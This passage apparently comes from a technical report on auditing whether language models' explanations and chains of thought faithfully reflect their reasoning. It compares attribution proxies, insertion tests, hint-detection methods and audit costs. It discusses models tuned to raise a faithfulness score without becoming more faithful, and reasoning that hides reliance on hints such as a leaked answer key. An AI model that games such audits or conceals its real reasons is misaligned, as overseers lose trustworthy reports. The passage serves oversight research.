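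For LIME, Admoni and colleagues made 500 altered copies of each prompt, replacing the removed tokens with padding tokens. They ran the other method, layer integrated gradients, with 25 steps. They compared the answer's attributions with the explanation's using cosine similarity, which CC-SHAP also uses, and Spearman correlation. Cosine similarity depends mostly on the few tokens with large scores. Spearman correlation compares only how the tokens rank by score, so the many tokens with small scores matter much more.

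CC-SHAP also gives every token of the explanation equal weight, whereas the bank attributes the log-probability of the whole explanation, which gives the most weight to the tokens that depend most on the prompt. The LIME version could therefore disagree with CC-SHAP even if LIME reproduced Shapley values exactly.

At four minutes per explanation, CC-SHAP would have taken about 14,000 hours to score five explanations of every question from both models. But LIME used 500 altered prompts for each answer or explanation, while CC-SHAP draws 201 for a 100-token prompt, so any time LIME saved probably comes from how the software processes the text. An auditor who can run 500 prompts for LIME can use the same number to estimate Shapley values with KernelSHAP.

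### Choosing the best of five explanations

Admoni and colleagues used LIME and integrated gradients to rank the five explanations of each answer to 10,880 ECQA questions. The two methods picked the same best explanation about 20% of the time, which is the rate expected by chance with five explanations.

The paper describes the agreement as moderate because the methods' top threes often overlapped, at a rate of about 0.6. It doesn't define this figure, but the two most likely definitions both give 0.6 by chance. If it is the average share of the top three that both methods had in common, two random selections of three from five explanations share 1.8 on average, or 60%. If it is how often one method's favourite was in the other's top three, the chance level is 3/5. Under either definition, neither this figure nor the top-one rate of 0.2 is evidence of agreement. Rounding doesn't change this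 much, because a top-one rate of 24%, which would also round to 0.2, would correspond to a correlation of only about 0.1 if the scores were normally distributed.

Picking the best of five explanations is harder than most auditors need the task to be. The same model wrote all five for the same answer, so they may be very similar. The two methods might agree better on which explanations are suspicious when comparing a model's answers to different questions, but the paper doesn't report this.

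Noise in LIME could account for much of the disagreement. For the 8B model on ECQA, the best of the five explanations had an average Spearman score of 0.318 under LIME and the worst had 0.051. Admoni and colleagues take this gap as a sign that Spearman correlation detects real differences between explanations, but noise alone would also separate the best of five scores from the worst. If the order of an explanation's attributions were random, its Spearman score would have a standard deviation of 1/√(m − 1) for a prompt of m tokens, and the best and worst of five would differ by 2.33 times that on average. For 77 tokens, a plausible length for a short question with its answer options, the average gap would be 0.267, the same as the observed gap. The average score was 0.185, so the attributions are not all noise, but the differences among the five explanations could be.

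In a test on speech classifiers, *On the reliability of feature attribution methods for speech classification* (2025) found that LIME's attributions at fine time resolution agreed across random seeds barely more than shuffled attributions did. Integrated gradients was generally the most reliable method. However, the KernelSHAP word rankings in Delaunay's study were fairly stable with 512 coalitions. The simplest check would be to rerun LIME on the same explanations with new random prompts. If its top choice often changed, noise alone could explain why it disagrees with integrated gradients.

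### The order of the two Llama models

Admoni and colleagues don't compare the two models' faithfulness, but the averages in their table give a ranking. The table below gives the averages over the five explanations, multiplied by 100.

| Questions | Attribution method | Spearman, 8B | Spearman, 3B | Cosine, 8B | Cosine, 3B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ECQA | LIME | 18.47 | 22.28 | 8.18 | 1.65 |
| ECQA | Integrated gradients | 41.70 | 38.72 | 1.67 | 2.25 |
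| ARC-Easy | LIME | 12.44 | 19.68 | 14.16 | 5.86 |
| ARC-Easy | Integrated gradients | 46.42 | 45.58 | 1.78 | 2.04 |
| ARC-Challenge | LIME | 11.48 | 18.44 | 16.07 | 8.29 |
| ARC-Challenge | Integrated gradients | 44.87 | 41.43 | 1.67 | 1.90 |

By Spearman correlation, the 3B model ranks first on all three sets of questions with LIME, and the 8B model ranks first on all three with integrated gradients. Using cosine similarity instead reverses all six rankings. An auditor could therefore report either model as more self-consistent, depending on which of four reasonable scores they chose.

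On CODAH, the paper reports no integrated gradients score for the 8B model. With LIME, the 8B model scored slightly higher by Spearman correlation, at 19.97 to 19.39, so the ranking can also depend on which questions are used.

The reversal is too large to be due to chance in which questions were sampled. The paper gives margins of error for separate test questions from ECQA and ARC-Easy, where the Spearman order also reverses. If these margins are standard errors, the gaps between the models are about 3 to 17 standard errors.

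A more likely cause is that LIME's error differs between the models. Suppose both models have a true Spearman score of 0.40, but noise in LIME reduces it to 46% of that for the 8B model and 56% for the 3B model. They would then score 0.18 and 0.22, close to their real LIME scores on ECQA. Such noise would affect cosine similarity less, because cosine similarity depends mostly on the largest attributions, which are easier to tell apart from noise. This could explain why the 8B model leads on cosine similarity but trails on Spearman, although nobody has measured the noise for either model.

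The cosine scores from integrated gradients deserve less weight. They are all around 0.02, where 0 means unrelated, even though the Spearman scores from the same attributions are around 0.4. Perhaps a few tokens have very large attributions that don't match between the answer and the explanation.

The comparison is also flawed because Admoni and colleagues ran LIME on an optimised implementation of the Llama models and integrated gradients on the original one. They describe the difference as minor, but the 8B model answered 71.1% of ECQA questions correctly in the LIME run and 66.5% in the integrated gradients run. Across the three datasets in the table, its accuracy differed by 4 to 6 percentage points between the runs, compared with 1 to 4 for the 3B model. The change of implementation therefore affected the 8B model more than the 3B model, and this kind of error can reverse a ranking.

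It may also have affected the test on five explanations. According to the paper, both methods ranked the same explanations, but if the 8B model was tested, the two runs must have produced different answers to at least 4.6% of the ECQA questions. If each run also generated its own explanations, the methods sometimes ranked different texts, and poor agreement would be unsurprising.

These results don't show which order is right. Running CC-SHAP on the same saved answers would take about 27 hours for 200 answers from each model, and it would show only which version better matches CC-SHAP. With only two models, a match could easily be luck. The saved answers do show that at least one of the two proxies would order the models differently from the reference measure, unless the reference measure produced a tie.

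### Training a model on the proxy

Admoni and colleagues also used the bank to train the models to explain themselves more consistently. For each answer, they took the explanations with the highest and lowest Spearman scores. They then used direct preference optimization (DPO), which trains a model to make the preferred text, here the higher-scoring explanation, more likely relative to the other. Accuracy changed by no more than 1.5%.

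The next table shows the change in average Spearman score, again multiplied by 100, for models tuned and tested on the same set of questions.

| Model and questions | Tuned and scored with LIME | Tuned and scored with integrated gradients | Tuned with integrated gradients, scored with LIME |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8B, ECQA | +2.36 | +1.14 | +0.05 |
| 3B, ECQA | +2.19 | +5.18 | −0.13 |
| 8B, ARC-Easy | +2.87 | +1.54 | −0.14 |
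| 3B, ARC-Easy | +2.44 | +3.09 | +0.15 |

Tuning raised the score used as the training signal, but tuning on integrated gradients left the LIME score essentially unchanged. The clearest case is the 3B model on ECQA, where the integrated gradients score rose by 14%. A 14% rise in the LIME score would have been about 2.7 points, well outside its margin of error of 0.57. For the 8B model on ECQA, a proportional rise would have been only 0.5 points, which the test could easily have missed. The paper also describes tests on models tuned with LIME and tests with KernelSHAP, but it gives numbers only for models tuned on integrated gradients and scored with LIME.

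The gains did carry over to new questions, so the models had learned something general that raises LIME scores. Models tuned with LIME on ECQA or ARC-Easy scored 1.5 to 2.6 points higher with LIME on CODAH and ARC-Challenge. But the gains depended on the model. In a smaller test with Qwen 2.5 7B, the scores of the best and worst explanations rose by only 0.04 points and the median fell by 0.93.

### Different notions of relevance, or a gamed score

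Admoni and colleagues conclude that self-consistency has several dimensions, because each attribution method defines an input's importance differently. A gain in self-consistency measured with one method may not appear with another. They advise researchers to choose the method whose assumptions fit their purpose.

Sarpong and Commey offer some support for this view, arguing that a disagreement between attribution methods is informative only if the methods share the same output, baseline, path and kind of alteration. Otherwise the methods compute different quantities, and there is no reason to expect them to agree. In the bank, LIME and integrated gradients explained the same kind of output but altered the prompt in different ways. Sarpong and Commey also cite an earlier comparison of six attribution methods, in which methods that people treat as interchangeable had median rank correlations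 below 0.5.

Attribution methods that define relevance differently should agree when an explanation improves. Suppose a model used to base its explanation on an irrelevant word and now bases it on the word that decided its answer. The score should rise under any attribution method that can identify the decisive word. If it rises under one method and doesn't move under another, either the change was not an improvement of this kind or the second method was too noisy to detect it. Neither possibility is a good reason to trust the first score as a proxy for CC-SHAP.

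The model may have learned to score better under the attribution method without becoming more self-consistent, which is a concern for an auditor. For example, a model tuned with LIME might learn to respond to padding tokens similarly when it answers and when it explains. Its attributions would then match better on the altered prompts, even though its behavior on the original prompts had not changed.

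Admoni and colleagues reject this interpretation because cosine similarity also improved, by up to 92.8%, although they trained only on Spearman correlation. They argue that exploiting the method's noise would have lowered cosine similarity. This argument is weak because both scores use the same attributions. If the model learned to react to padding tokens in the same way both times, cosine similarity would rise too. The 92.8% gain is also small in absolute terms, from 0.011 to 0.021, and is for the worst of the five explanations.

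Another result weakens the case that the gains come from better explanations. Admoni and colleagues tested some tuned models as explainers only, with the original model still giving the answers. For the 3B model on ECQA, only 0.45 of the 5.18-point gain on integrated gradients remained, so most of the gain appeared only when the tuned model also gave the answers. But for the 8B model with LIME, 2.00 of the 2.36 points remained. Scoring the old explanations with the tuned model would be a useful control. If their scores also rose, the tuning would have changed how the model responds to the prompt rather than how well it explains itself.

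The score can also change a lot unintentionally. When Admoni and colleagues fine-tuned the 8B model on only the highest-scoring ECQA explanations, without the rejected ones, its average LIME score fell from 18.2 to 10.7, a larger change than the gap between the two original models. Ordinary fine-tuning could therefore change a model's place in a ranking even if its developer didn't know about the proxy.

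Deliberate tuning is a more obvious risk. On the ARC-Easy test questions, tuning on integrated gradients raised the 3B model's score from 43.2 to 46.2, slightly above the original 8B model's 45.6. The lead is within the margin of error, but tuning closed a 2.4-point gap while barely changing the 3B model's LIME score. *Challenges in Explanation Quality Evaluation* (2022) warns that a score can lose its validity in this way. *Goodhart's Law Applies to NLP's Explanation Benchmarks* (2023) gives an example from a related kind of benchmark, where simple methods reached much higher and sometimes near-perfect scores without selecting more faithful evidence.

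### When training on a proxy did carry over

Sun, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Investigating the Interplay between Contextual and Parametric Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness under Optimization*, found more encouraging results. They tuned Gemma 3 4B, Qwen 2.5 7B and Llama 3.1 8B on five measures of chain-of-thought faithfulness, one at a time. Four of the measures damage or reword the reasoning, and the fifth makes the model unlearn it. CC-SHAP took five minutes per answer, so they used it only to test the tuned models. The CC-SHAP score rose after tuning in 54 of 60 cases.

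The gains were small, however, averaging between 0.004 and 0.033 for each training measure and question set. The 60 cases also share only six starting scores, one for each combination of model and question set. If one of these was low by chance, all ten tuned versions compared with it would appear to have improved more than they did. The study gives no confidence intervals for CC-SHAP and has no control group tuned on randomly chosen pairs. On one of the two question sets, every tuned model also became more accurate, so the tuning had changed more than the explanations.

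The gains carried over less reliably among the four measures that damage or reword the reasoning. Tuning on one of them improved another in 96 of 144 cases. Tuning on Adding Mistakes made Paraphrasing worse in 8 of 12 cases. Sun and colleagues suggest that these two conflict because Adding Mistakes rewards a model for changing its answer when its reasoning changes, while Paraphrasing rewards it for keeping its answer when only the wording changes.

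So training on a proxy can sometimes improve the reference measure, but a higher proxy score isn't enough to show that it has. An auditor who suspects that a developer tuned a model on the proxy can score a sample of the model's answers with a second attribution method, which the developer should not know in advance. If an earlier version of the model is available, the auditor should score it too, because a rise on the proxy with no change on the second method would be a warning sign. The auditor should then run CC-SHAP on some answers from both versions before accepting the model's new place in the ranking.

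## Text-only tests and keyword detectors in place of probabilities and judges

The attribution methods described so far need output probabilities or weights, either from the model under audit or from a smaller substitute. An auditor who can only send prompts and read replies usually has to use behavioural tests, which change the prompt in a known way and check whether the explanation mentions the change. To make these tests cheaper, the auditor can record whether the answer changed instead of measuring how far its probability moved, and can search the explanation for keywords instead of paying another model to judge it. Dropping the probabilities changes the scores little on average, but replacing the judge with keywords can reverse the ranking of models.

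### Inserting a word and looking for it in the explanation

Siegel, Heess and colleagues (2024), in *The Probabilities Also Matter*, introduced the correlational counterfactual test (CCT), which inserts a random adjective or adverb into a question and reruns the model. In one example, Llama 2 70B was asked whether some horses pulling a carriage were scrawny. Inserting "joyous" before "horses" shifted the answer probabilities by 0.7, and the model's new explanation was that the horses were joyous and therefore not scrawny. The explanation mentioned the word that had shifted the probabilities, as a faithful explanation should.

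The size of the shift is the total variation distance between the probabilities before the insertion, P, and after it, Q:

$$\mathrm{TVD}=\tfrac{1}{2}\sum_{x}|P(x)-Q(x)|$$

The sum covers all possible answers x. In one example, Qwen 2.5 72B was asked whether a text implied that an older man was outdoors. Inserting "greyish" before "building" cut the probability of "neutral" from 99.8% to 6.1% and raised that of "entailment" from 0.2% to 93.8%, which gives a distance of 0.94. The model's explanation mentioned only that the man was sweeping the ground and left out "greyish", the word that had changed the answer.

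The CCT is the correlation between the distance and the mentions over many insertions. With E equal to 1 if the new explanation contains the inserted word and 0 if it doesn't,

$$\mathrm{CCT}=\operatorname{corr}(E,\mathrm{TVD})$$

An older version, the Counterfactual Test (CT), considers only the insertions that changed the answer and reports the share of those words that the explanations mention. A model can get a perfect CT score by repeating the whole question as its explanation. Llama 2 70B did something similar on ECQA when it answered before explaining. Its explanations repeated so much of the question that whether they mentioned a word was only weakly related to whether the word had mattered. Its CT score was slightly higher on ECQA than on e-SNLI (76% versus 71%), but its CCT was much lower (0.08 versus 0.41).

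### Leaving out the probabilities

Siegel, Heess and colleagues (2025), in *Verbosity Tradeoffs and the Impact of Scale*, proposed a version that works from text alone. The phi-CCT replaces the distance with I, which is 1 if the model's answer changed and 0 if it didn't:

$$\text{phi-CCT}=\operatorname{corr}(E,I)$$

The phi-CCT is named after the phi coefficient, the correlation between two yes-or-no variables. It doesn't need probabilities, but it still requires running the model. The study used 20,000 insertions per dataset, and each combination of model, dataset and prompt took about 40 GPU hours on average.

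Across 75 models from 13 families, the phi-CCT predicted the CCT with an R² of 0.92, compared with 0.09 for the older CT. The phi-CCT predicts it well because most insertions barely move the probabilities and medium-sized shifts are rare. Such shifts matter because the phi-CCT counts a move from 49% to 51% as a change but a move from 1% to 49% as no change. Instruction tuning tends to push probabilities towards 0 or 1, but the result doesn't depend on it, since R² was 0.94 for models without it.

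An R² of 0.92 is good evidence that the phi-CCT measures nearly the same thing as the CCT, but it doesn't show whether the two rank models the same way. Each data point is one model on one dataset with one prompt style, and scores can differ more between datasets than between models, as the two Llama scores show. The models also ranged from half a billion parameters to more than 70 billion, which made many pairs easy to order.

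The phi-CCT could misrank models with close CCT scores. Across the three Llama 2 models, three datasets and two prompt orders in the 2024 paper, the CCT had a standard deviation of about 0.11. If the phi-CCT left 8% of that variance unexplained, its typical error would be about 0.03. Llama 2 7B and 13B scored 0.245 and 0.227 on e-SNLI, so with independent errors of that size, the phi-CCT would rank them correctly only about two times in three.

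### When insertions rarely change the answer

The CCT and the phi-CCT share a weakness that can put models in the wrong order. Let t be the share of explanations that mention the inserted word when it changed the answer, and f the share that mention it when it didn't. Let k be the number of insertions that changed the answer divided by the number that didn't. Then

$$\text{phi-CCT}=\frac{\sqrt{k}\,(t-f)}{\sqrt{(tk+f)\,\bigl((1-t)k+1-f\bigr)}}$$

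Suppose a model's explanations mention 80% of the inserted words that changed its answer and 20% of those that didn't. If half of the insertions change the answer, k, the ratio of changes to non-changes, is 1 and the score is 0.60. If k is 0.1, the same mention rates give a score of 0.40. On ComVE, a common-sense dataset, only 1.4% of insertions changed the answer of Qwen 2.5 72B, which would lower the score to 0.17.

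The value of k depends on the model as well as the dataset, because some models change their answers more easily than others. Suppose model A has the mention rates above and a k of 0.1, so it scores 0.40. Model B mentions 70% of the words that mattered and 25% of those that didn't, so both of its rates are worse than A's. But if half of the insertions change B's answer, B scores 0.45 and ranks above A. The CCT is also sensitive to this imbalance.

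Short explanations also tend to score higher when inserted words rarely change the model's answer, because mentioning a word that had no effect lowers the score more than omitting one that had an effect. Qwen 2.5 72B therefore scored higher on both tests when the prompt asked for concise explanations than when it asked for comprehensive ones.

### F-AUROC

Siegel and colleagues suggest treating the explanation as a detector of words that mattered. Their score, F-AUROC, uses only t and f, which don't depend on k. They ask each model for explanations at five levels of detail, from very concise to very comprehensive, and plot t against f for each level. They add the points for never mentioning the word and always mentioning it, draw the tightest convex outline around the points, and measure the area under it. A model whose mentions carry no information scores 0.5 and a perfect one scores 1.

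With a single level of detail, the area is (1 + t − f)/2, which correctly ranks model A (0.80) above model B (0.725). Using several levels also keeps a model's default length from deciding its score. Suppose a model's concise explanations have t = 0.5 and f = 0.1, and its comprehensive ones have t = 0.9 and f = 0.4. Phi-CCT is higher for the concise explanations when k is 0.1 (0.34 against 0.29) and for the comprehensive ones when k is 1 (0.52 against 0.44). F-AUROC combines both levels into one score, 0.805, which does not depend on k.

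F-AUROC takes five times as many runs as a single level of detail, and it doesn't solve the problem of having too few changed answers. At ComVE's rate, 1,000 insertions would give only 14 changes, so a t of 0.80 would have a standard error of about 0.11. Noise also tends to raise the score, because the outline keeps the points that lie furthest out by chance. Auditors should set a fixed number of changed answers per model rather than a fixed number of insertions.

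Within each family, larger models had higher F-AUROC scores. This trend is clearer than those found with other measures of faithfulness, and the choice of tasks may explain it. On common-sense questions, the words that should change the answer are mostly the ones that do change a capable model's answer. A model could therefore score well by giving the explanation a person would find plausible, without any access to its own reasons. Siegel and colleagues make this point and warn that tests on natural tasks may overestimate faithfulness when a model would conceal its real reasons.

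The test also has narrower limitations. It finds mentions by matching strings, so it misses synonyms and counts a word as mentioned even when the explanation calls it irrelevant. Like leave-one-out, it misses redundant reasons.

### Training on the phi-CCT

A developer can raise a model's phi-CCT by training on it. In *Training Large Language Models for Self-Explanation Faithfulness*, Cheah, Siegel and colleagues (2026) rewarded Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen3 8B whenever their explanations mentioned an insertion that had changed the answer or omitted one that hadn't. Scores rose from near zero to as much as 0.664, and reached 0.691 on a dataset not used in training.

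The improvement mostly didn't carry over to other kinds of insertion. Training Llama on random words helped somewhat with phrases expressing a user's opinion, but training it on opinions didn't help with random words. Qwen showed no transfer in either direction. A high phi-CCT therefore doesn't show that a model will disclose other influences. An auditor can guard against this kind of training by using a type of insertion that the developer is unlikely to have trained on.

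Text-only tests also give different results from one another. Dhaini, Dejl and colleagues (2026) scored the same explanations with two of them in *When Do Explanations Help In-Context Learning?* One combines three checks, including whether the model can answer questions about its explanation. The other rewrites the explanation to support a different answer and checks whether the model then gives that answer. The two tests gave opposite labels to about half of the explanations.

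Some of that disagreement comes from the cut-off, because Dhaini and colleagues labelled only the top quarter of scores on the combined test as faithful. If the rewriting test passed three-quarters of the explanations, the labels would differ on at least half of them even if both tests ranked the explanations identically. But if it passed half, two unrelated tests would disagree on 50% of them.

### Detecting whether the reasoning acknowledges a hint

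Another common behavioural test, used by Jia and colleagues, checks whether the chain-of-thought acknowledges a hint that changed the answer. Reading thousands of chains by hand takes too long, so researchers use keyword searches or a language-model judge.

Young (2026), in *Measuring Faithfulness Depends on How You Measure*, compared three such detectors on the same text from 10,276 cases. In each case, one of 12 open-weight reasoning models had switched its answer on a multiple-choice question to a wrong one that a hint suggested. The first detector was a set of 38 regular expressions (regex), search patterns for phrases such as "the professor suggested", and cost nothing to run. The second was a pipeline that accepted every regex match and sent the remaining cases to three language models, which decided by majority vote. The third used Claude Sonnet 4 to judge every case, at a total cost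 of $48.99.

The table shows the share of cases each detector marked as faithful, with the model's rank in brackets.

| Model | Regex | Pipeline | Sonnet |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale | 94.4% (2) | 97.6% (2) | 89.9% (1) |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 78.4% (6) | 94.7% (5) | 84.9% (2) |
| OLMo-3.1-32B | 66.5% (9) | 71.9% (9) | 81.0% (3) |
| Step-3.5-Flash | 93.2% (3) | 96.0% (3) | 75.3% (4) |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 91.6% (4) | 94.8% (4) | 74.8% (5) |
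| MiniMax-M2.5 | 85.5% (5) | 91.2% (6) | 73.1% (6) |
| Qwen3.5-27B | 97.5% (1) | 98.9% (1) | 68.3% (7) |
| ERNIE-4.5-21B | 67.6% (8) | 75.1% (8) | 62.8% (8) |
| Nemotron-Nano-9B | 37.5% (11) | 67.4% (10) | 60.9% (9) |
| OLMo-3-7B | 70.9% (7) | 80.2% (7) | 56.9% (10) |
| QwQ-32B | 55.1% (10) | 66.5% (11) | 56.3% (11) |
| Seed-1.6-Flash | 26.5% (12) | 37.1% (12) | 39.7% (12) |
| All cases | 74.4% | 82.6% | 69.7% |

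Regex and the pipeline rank the models almost identically. Their Spearman correlation is 0.99, and they order 64 of the 66 pairs of models the same way. This is weak support for regex, because the pipeline includes it and regex matches make up 90% of the cases the pipeline marked as faithful.

Regex and Sonnet have a correlation of 0.63 and agree on the order of 49 of the 66 model pairs. With 12 models, the 95% interval for that correlation runs from about 0.02 to 0.90, so it is weak evidence of how regex would do on other models. The largest reversals in the table, however, are too big to be noise. Qwen3.5-27B falls from first under regex to seventh under Sonnet, and OLMo-3.1-32B rises from ninth to third. Qwen leads OLMo by 31 points under regex and trails by 13 under Sonnet, while the standard error of each rate is at most 1.5 points. Eleven of the 17 reversed pairs involve at least one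 of these two models.

Young notes that the overall regex rate is closer to Sonnet's than the pipeline's is, and suggests regex as a low-cost baseline. But the averages are close only because large errors cancel out. Regex is 29 points above Sonnet for Qwen3.5-27B and 23 points below it for Nemotron. The pipeline's ranking of the models is slightly closer to Sonnet's than the regex ranking is, with a correlation of 0.67.

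### Mentioning a hint and depending on it

The detectors disagree mainly because regex checks whether the chain-of-thought mentions the hint, while the Sonnet judge had to decide whether the chain showed the answer depending on the hint. If a model writes that a professor suggested B, then analyses the problem and reports that it also arrives at B, regex marks the chain as faithful because it mentions the professor. Sonnet marks it as unfaithful because it presents the answer as the result of independent analysis.

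The disagreement therefore varies with the kind of hint. The next table compares Sonnet with the pipeline, because the paper's regex rates by hint type average 82%, which doesn't match its overall regex rate of 74.4%. The last two columns count the cases that only one detector marked as faithful.

| Hint | Pipeline | Sonnet | Kappa | Pipeline only | Sonnet only |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A professor favours the answer | 97.3% | 53.9% | 0.06 | 883 | 2 |
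| The model chose it in an earlier conversation | 68.6% | 35.5% | 0.11 | 267 | 52 |
| A metadata tag contains it | 60.4% | 69.9% | 0.36 | 151 | 297 |
| The automatic grader expects it | 80.6% | 77.7% | 0.42 | 313 | 230 |
| It comes from a stolen answer key | 88.4% | 79.4% | 0.35 | 432 | 141 |

For the professor hint, the pipeline accepted almost every case, including nearly all of the 54% that Sonnet accepted, so it can't separate those cases from the rest. Kappa between the two detectors was only 0.06, but with such different acceptance rates it couldn't have exceeded 0.064. The low value therefore doesn't show that the detectors are nearly unrelated.

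With metadata hints, regex can make the opposite error and miss a reference. A model might write that an answer fits "the expected format", which Sonnet can count as a reference to the metadata although no regex pattern matches it. Regex misses paraphrases like this but counts passing mentions. The balance between these errors depends on how each model writes, so the net error differs between models.

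Dependence is closer than mention to the definition of faithfulness in this experiment, because adding the hint had moved the model to the hinted answer in every case. If the chain mentions the professor but attributes the answer to independent analysis, it probably misdescribes what happened. A mention may still be enough for someone who only wants a warning that a hint was present, but some regex patterns are too loose even for that. One matches a statement that the model shouldn't use the leaked information, so a model that wrote this and then gave the leaked answer would pass.

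The difference between mention and dependence doesn't fully explain why the pipeline's three judges and Sonnet disagree. *Lie to Me* (Young, 2026), the companion study that produced the data, reports that the three judges received the same instructions about dependence as Sonnet. But of the OLMo-3.1-32B cases that regex missed, the three judges accepted 16%, and Sonnet must have accepted at least 43% to reach its total. One likely reason is that the three judges saw only 4,000 characters of each chain, while Sonnet saw 8,000, taken from the beginning and the end. This model's chains had a median length of 3,290 tokens, or perhaps 13,000 characters, so truncation could easily have removed an acknowledgement near the end. Truncation hurts models that write long chains more than others.

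### The mix of hints and the text that gets searched

The ranking can change even with Sonnet as the only judge, because each model followed a different mix of hints and its overall rate gives most weight to the types it followed most often. Qwen3.5-27B had a Sonnet rate of 24.2% on professor hints and 96.4% on grader hints. If the five hint types count equally, Qwen rises from seventh to third, and GPT-OSS-120B falls from second to fifth. Young describes the relative rankings as stable across the two main detectors, but a correlation of 0.67 between them doesn't support this. An auditor should publish the rates by hint type and weight them equally for every model.

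Keyword detection results also depend on which text is searched. Many reasoning models write a long chain-of-thought and then a short final answer, and users may see only the answer. Young ran a keyword search on each part separately. On average, the keywords appeared in about 87.5% of the chains but only 28.6% of the final answers. For GPT-OSS-120B the rates were 93.0% and 0.0%, and for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale they were 97.8% and 5.3%. These two models were the most faithful when Sonnet judged the chains. Seed-1.6-Flash came last under all three detectors, but it had keywords in 29.8% of its final answers, so it would rank far above both if only final answers were searched. An audit therefore can't rank models if it uses chains for some and only final answers for others.

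These keyword rates are rough. *Why Models Know But Don't Say* (2026) uses the same kind of search, and its lists include "professor" and "unauthorized" but also "consistent", "source", "pattern" and "sequence". The paper calls keyword matching conservative because it misses paraphrases, but it can also produce false matches, since a model may write that an option is consistent with the evidence without referring to the hint. Longer texts give more chances for false matches, which probably widens the gap between chains and answers.

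### Scoring the cases where the hint had no effect

All three detectors in the comparison share a flaw with the older Counterfactual Test. They score only cases in which the hint changed the answer, so a model that always credited the hint would get a perfect score.

Results in *Making LLMs Say What They Think* (Hong, Ravfogel and colleagues, 2026) suggest that false credit is common enough to matter. The researchers trained probes on each model's internal activations to detect whether a hint had influenced it, and used a judge model to decide whether the chain-of-thought revealed reliance on the hint. When the probe detected an influence, the judge found that the chain-of-thought revealed it in 28.6% of cases for Llama 3.1 8B, 26.8% for Qwen3 8B, and 23.1% for Gemma 2 9B.

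Qwen3 8B also credited the hint in cases where the probe found no influence. These made up 9.0% of all its cases, compared with 3.7% where the chain credited the hint and the probe did find influence. For Gemma the figures were 2.0% and 9.0%. The probes were right 83% to 91% of the time, so some of these mismatches are probably probe errors. Still, the three models differ widely in how often an acknowledgement can be believed, and their acknowledgement rates, which are within six points of one another, don't show this.

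An auditor who has only text can correct for this by treating the hint like an inserted word and having the judge also read the cases where the hint didn't change the answer. This gives f as well as t, so (1 + t − f)/2 can be used to score both kinds of error. It needs no further runs of the audited models. Young's experiment already contained about 19,600 runs in which a text hint failed to move the model to the hinted answer. Judging them all with Sonnet would cost about $94, at less than half a cent per case, but the judge's instructions would need rewording because they assume that the answer changed.

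At that price there is little reason to use regex as a proxy for the judge, or even as a filter. Filtering would be safest for professor hints, where the auditor could reject cases without a match and send the rest to the judge, but this would remove only about 3% of the professor-hint cases. It would be better to spend the time on human labels, which Young's comparison lacks. People can tell from a chain-of-thought whether it presents the hint as a reason for the answer, even though they can't see whether the model used the hint. Around 50 labelled chains per model, half of them from cases where regex and the judge disagree, would show whether the judge makes different errors on different models. To estimate the judge's overall error, the auditor has to weight the two halves by how common each kind of case is.

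## Planning and paying for an audit of a frontier-scale model

A proxy is worth using only if the reference measure is too expensive, so an audit plan should start with prices. The table assumes a question of 100 tokens, a one-token answer and a 200-token explanation. Each altered copy of the question takes two runs, one of about 100 tokens to score the answer and one of about 300 to score the explanation. The last column gives the cost of 10,000 answers from DeepSeek V3, an open-weight model, at the token prices that Liu, Yu and colleagues list.

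| Measure | Model runs per answer | Access needed | Cost of 10,000 answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shapley sampling, as in CC-SHAP | 402 | Output probabilities | $217 |
| LIME, 500 altered copies | 1,000 | Output probabilities | $540 |
| Leave-one-out (LOO) | 202 | Output probabilities | $109 |
| Integrated gradients, 25 steps | 50 forward, 50 backward | Gradients | $81 |
| Gradient × input | 2 forward, 2 backward | Gradients | $3 |
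| Attribution patching | 4 forward, 2 backward | Activations and gradients | $4 |
| Text-only hint or insertion test | 2 written replies | Text | $5 |

"Output probabilities" here means the probability the model assigns to a fixed text, such as its own saved explanation, when that text follows a changed version of the question. Computing gradients or reading activations normally requires access to the model's weights.

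### Where the dollar figures come from

For AttriBoT, Liu, Kandpal and Raffel estimated compute as 2PT operations, where P is the number of parameters and T is the number of tokens. The estimate also works for a mixture-of-experts model if P counts only the active parameters, because such a model sends each token through only part of the network. DeepSeek V3 has 685 billion parameters, of which about 37 billion are active for any one token. CC-SHAP processes 201 × 400 = 80,400 tokens per answer, so running it on DeepSeek V3 takes about 5.9 × 10¹⁵ operations per answer, or about one minute on hardware that sustains 10¹⁴ operations per second.

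Ten thousand answers would take 165 hours, or about $500 at an assumed rent of $3 an hour for one accelerator. The table's $217 is based instead on a price of $0.27 per million input tokens, with a backward pass counted as two forward passes. The two estimates differ by a little more than a factor of two, which is close enough for planning.

DeepSeek V3 dates from December 2024, and newer models have overtaken it. An auditor can rescale the table for any model, because compute is proportional to the number of active parameters and cost is proportional to the token price. At the $2.50 per million tokens listed for GPT-4o in the same price list, CC-SHAP on 10,000 answers would cost about $2,000.

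These sums are surprisingly small given the running times that researchers report. At four minutes per example, 10,000 answers from each of ten models would take 278 machine-days, and Parcalabescu and Frank measured that rate on models with at most 40 billion parameters. DeepSeek V3 needs a bigger machine, with about eight large accelerators, because all 685 billion parameters have to be in memory even though each token uses few of them. If the eight accelerators together cost $24 an hour and each answer took four minutes, 10,000 answers would cost $16,000, or 74 times the token price.

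Idle hardware probably accounts for much of that gap. Running one short prompt at a time uses a small part of an accelerator's capacity, while a commercial service processes many prompts together. An auditor should therefore try to batch the altered copies before looking for a proxy, because batching, unlike a proxy, leaves the scores almost unchanged.

### What makes the bill grow

Long explanations raise the cost of every measure. If the model writes a 3,000-token chain-of-thought instead of a 200-token explanation, CC-SHAP costs about $1,740 for 10,000 answers instead of $217. Estimating Shapley values more precisely, with 2,048 coalitions instead of 201, raises the cost for 200-token explanations from $217 to $2,200.

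Long prompts cost more, because both the number of runs and the length of each run grow with the prompt. For a 10,000-token prompt, CC-SHAP would draw 20,001 coalitions and process about 400 million tokens, which would cost $109 for a single answer. Dividing the prompt into 100 passages and treating each as one part reduces the cost to $1.10. The result is coarser, but for a long document or an agent's record of its actions, an auditor probably cares more about which passage mattered than which word did.

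Lack of access to a model's token probabilities can be a bigger obstacle than compute. An auditor who sees only text could estimate the probability of a one-token answer by asking the same question repeatedly and counting how often that answer appears. A standard error of 0.05 can take 100 replies, so 201 coalitions would take 20,100 replies per answer. Counting doesn't work for a 200-token explanation, because the model will almost never write the same one twice.

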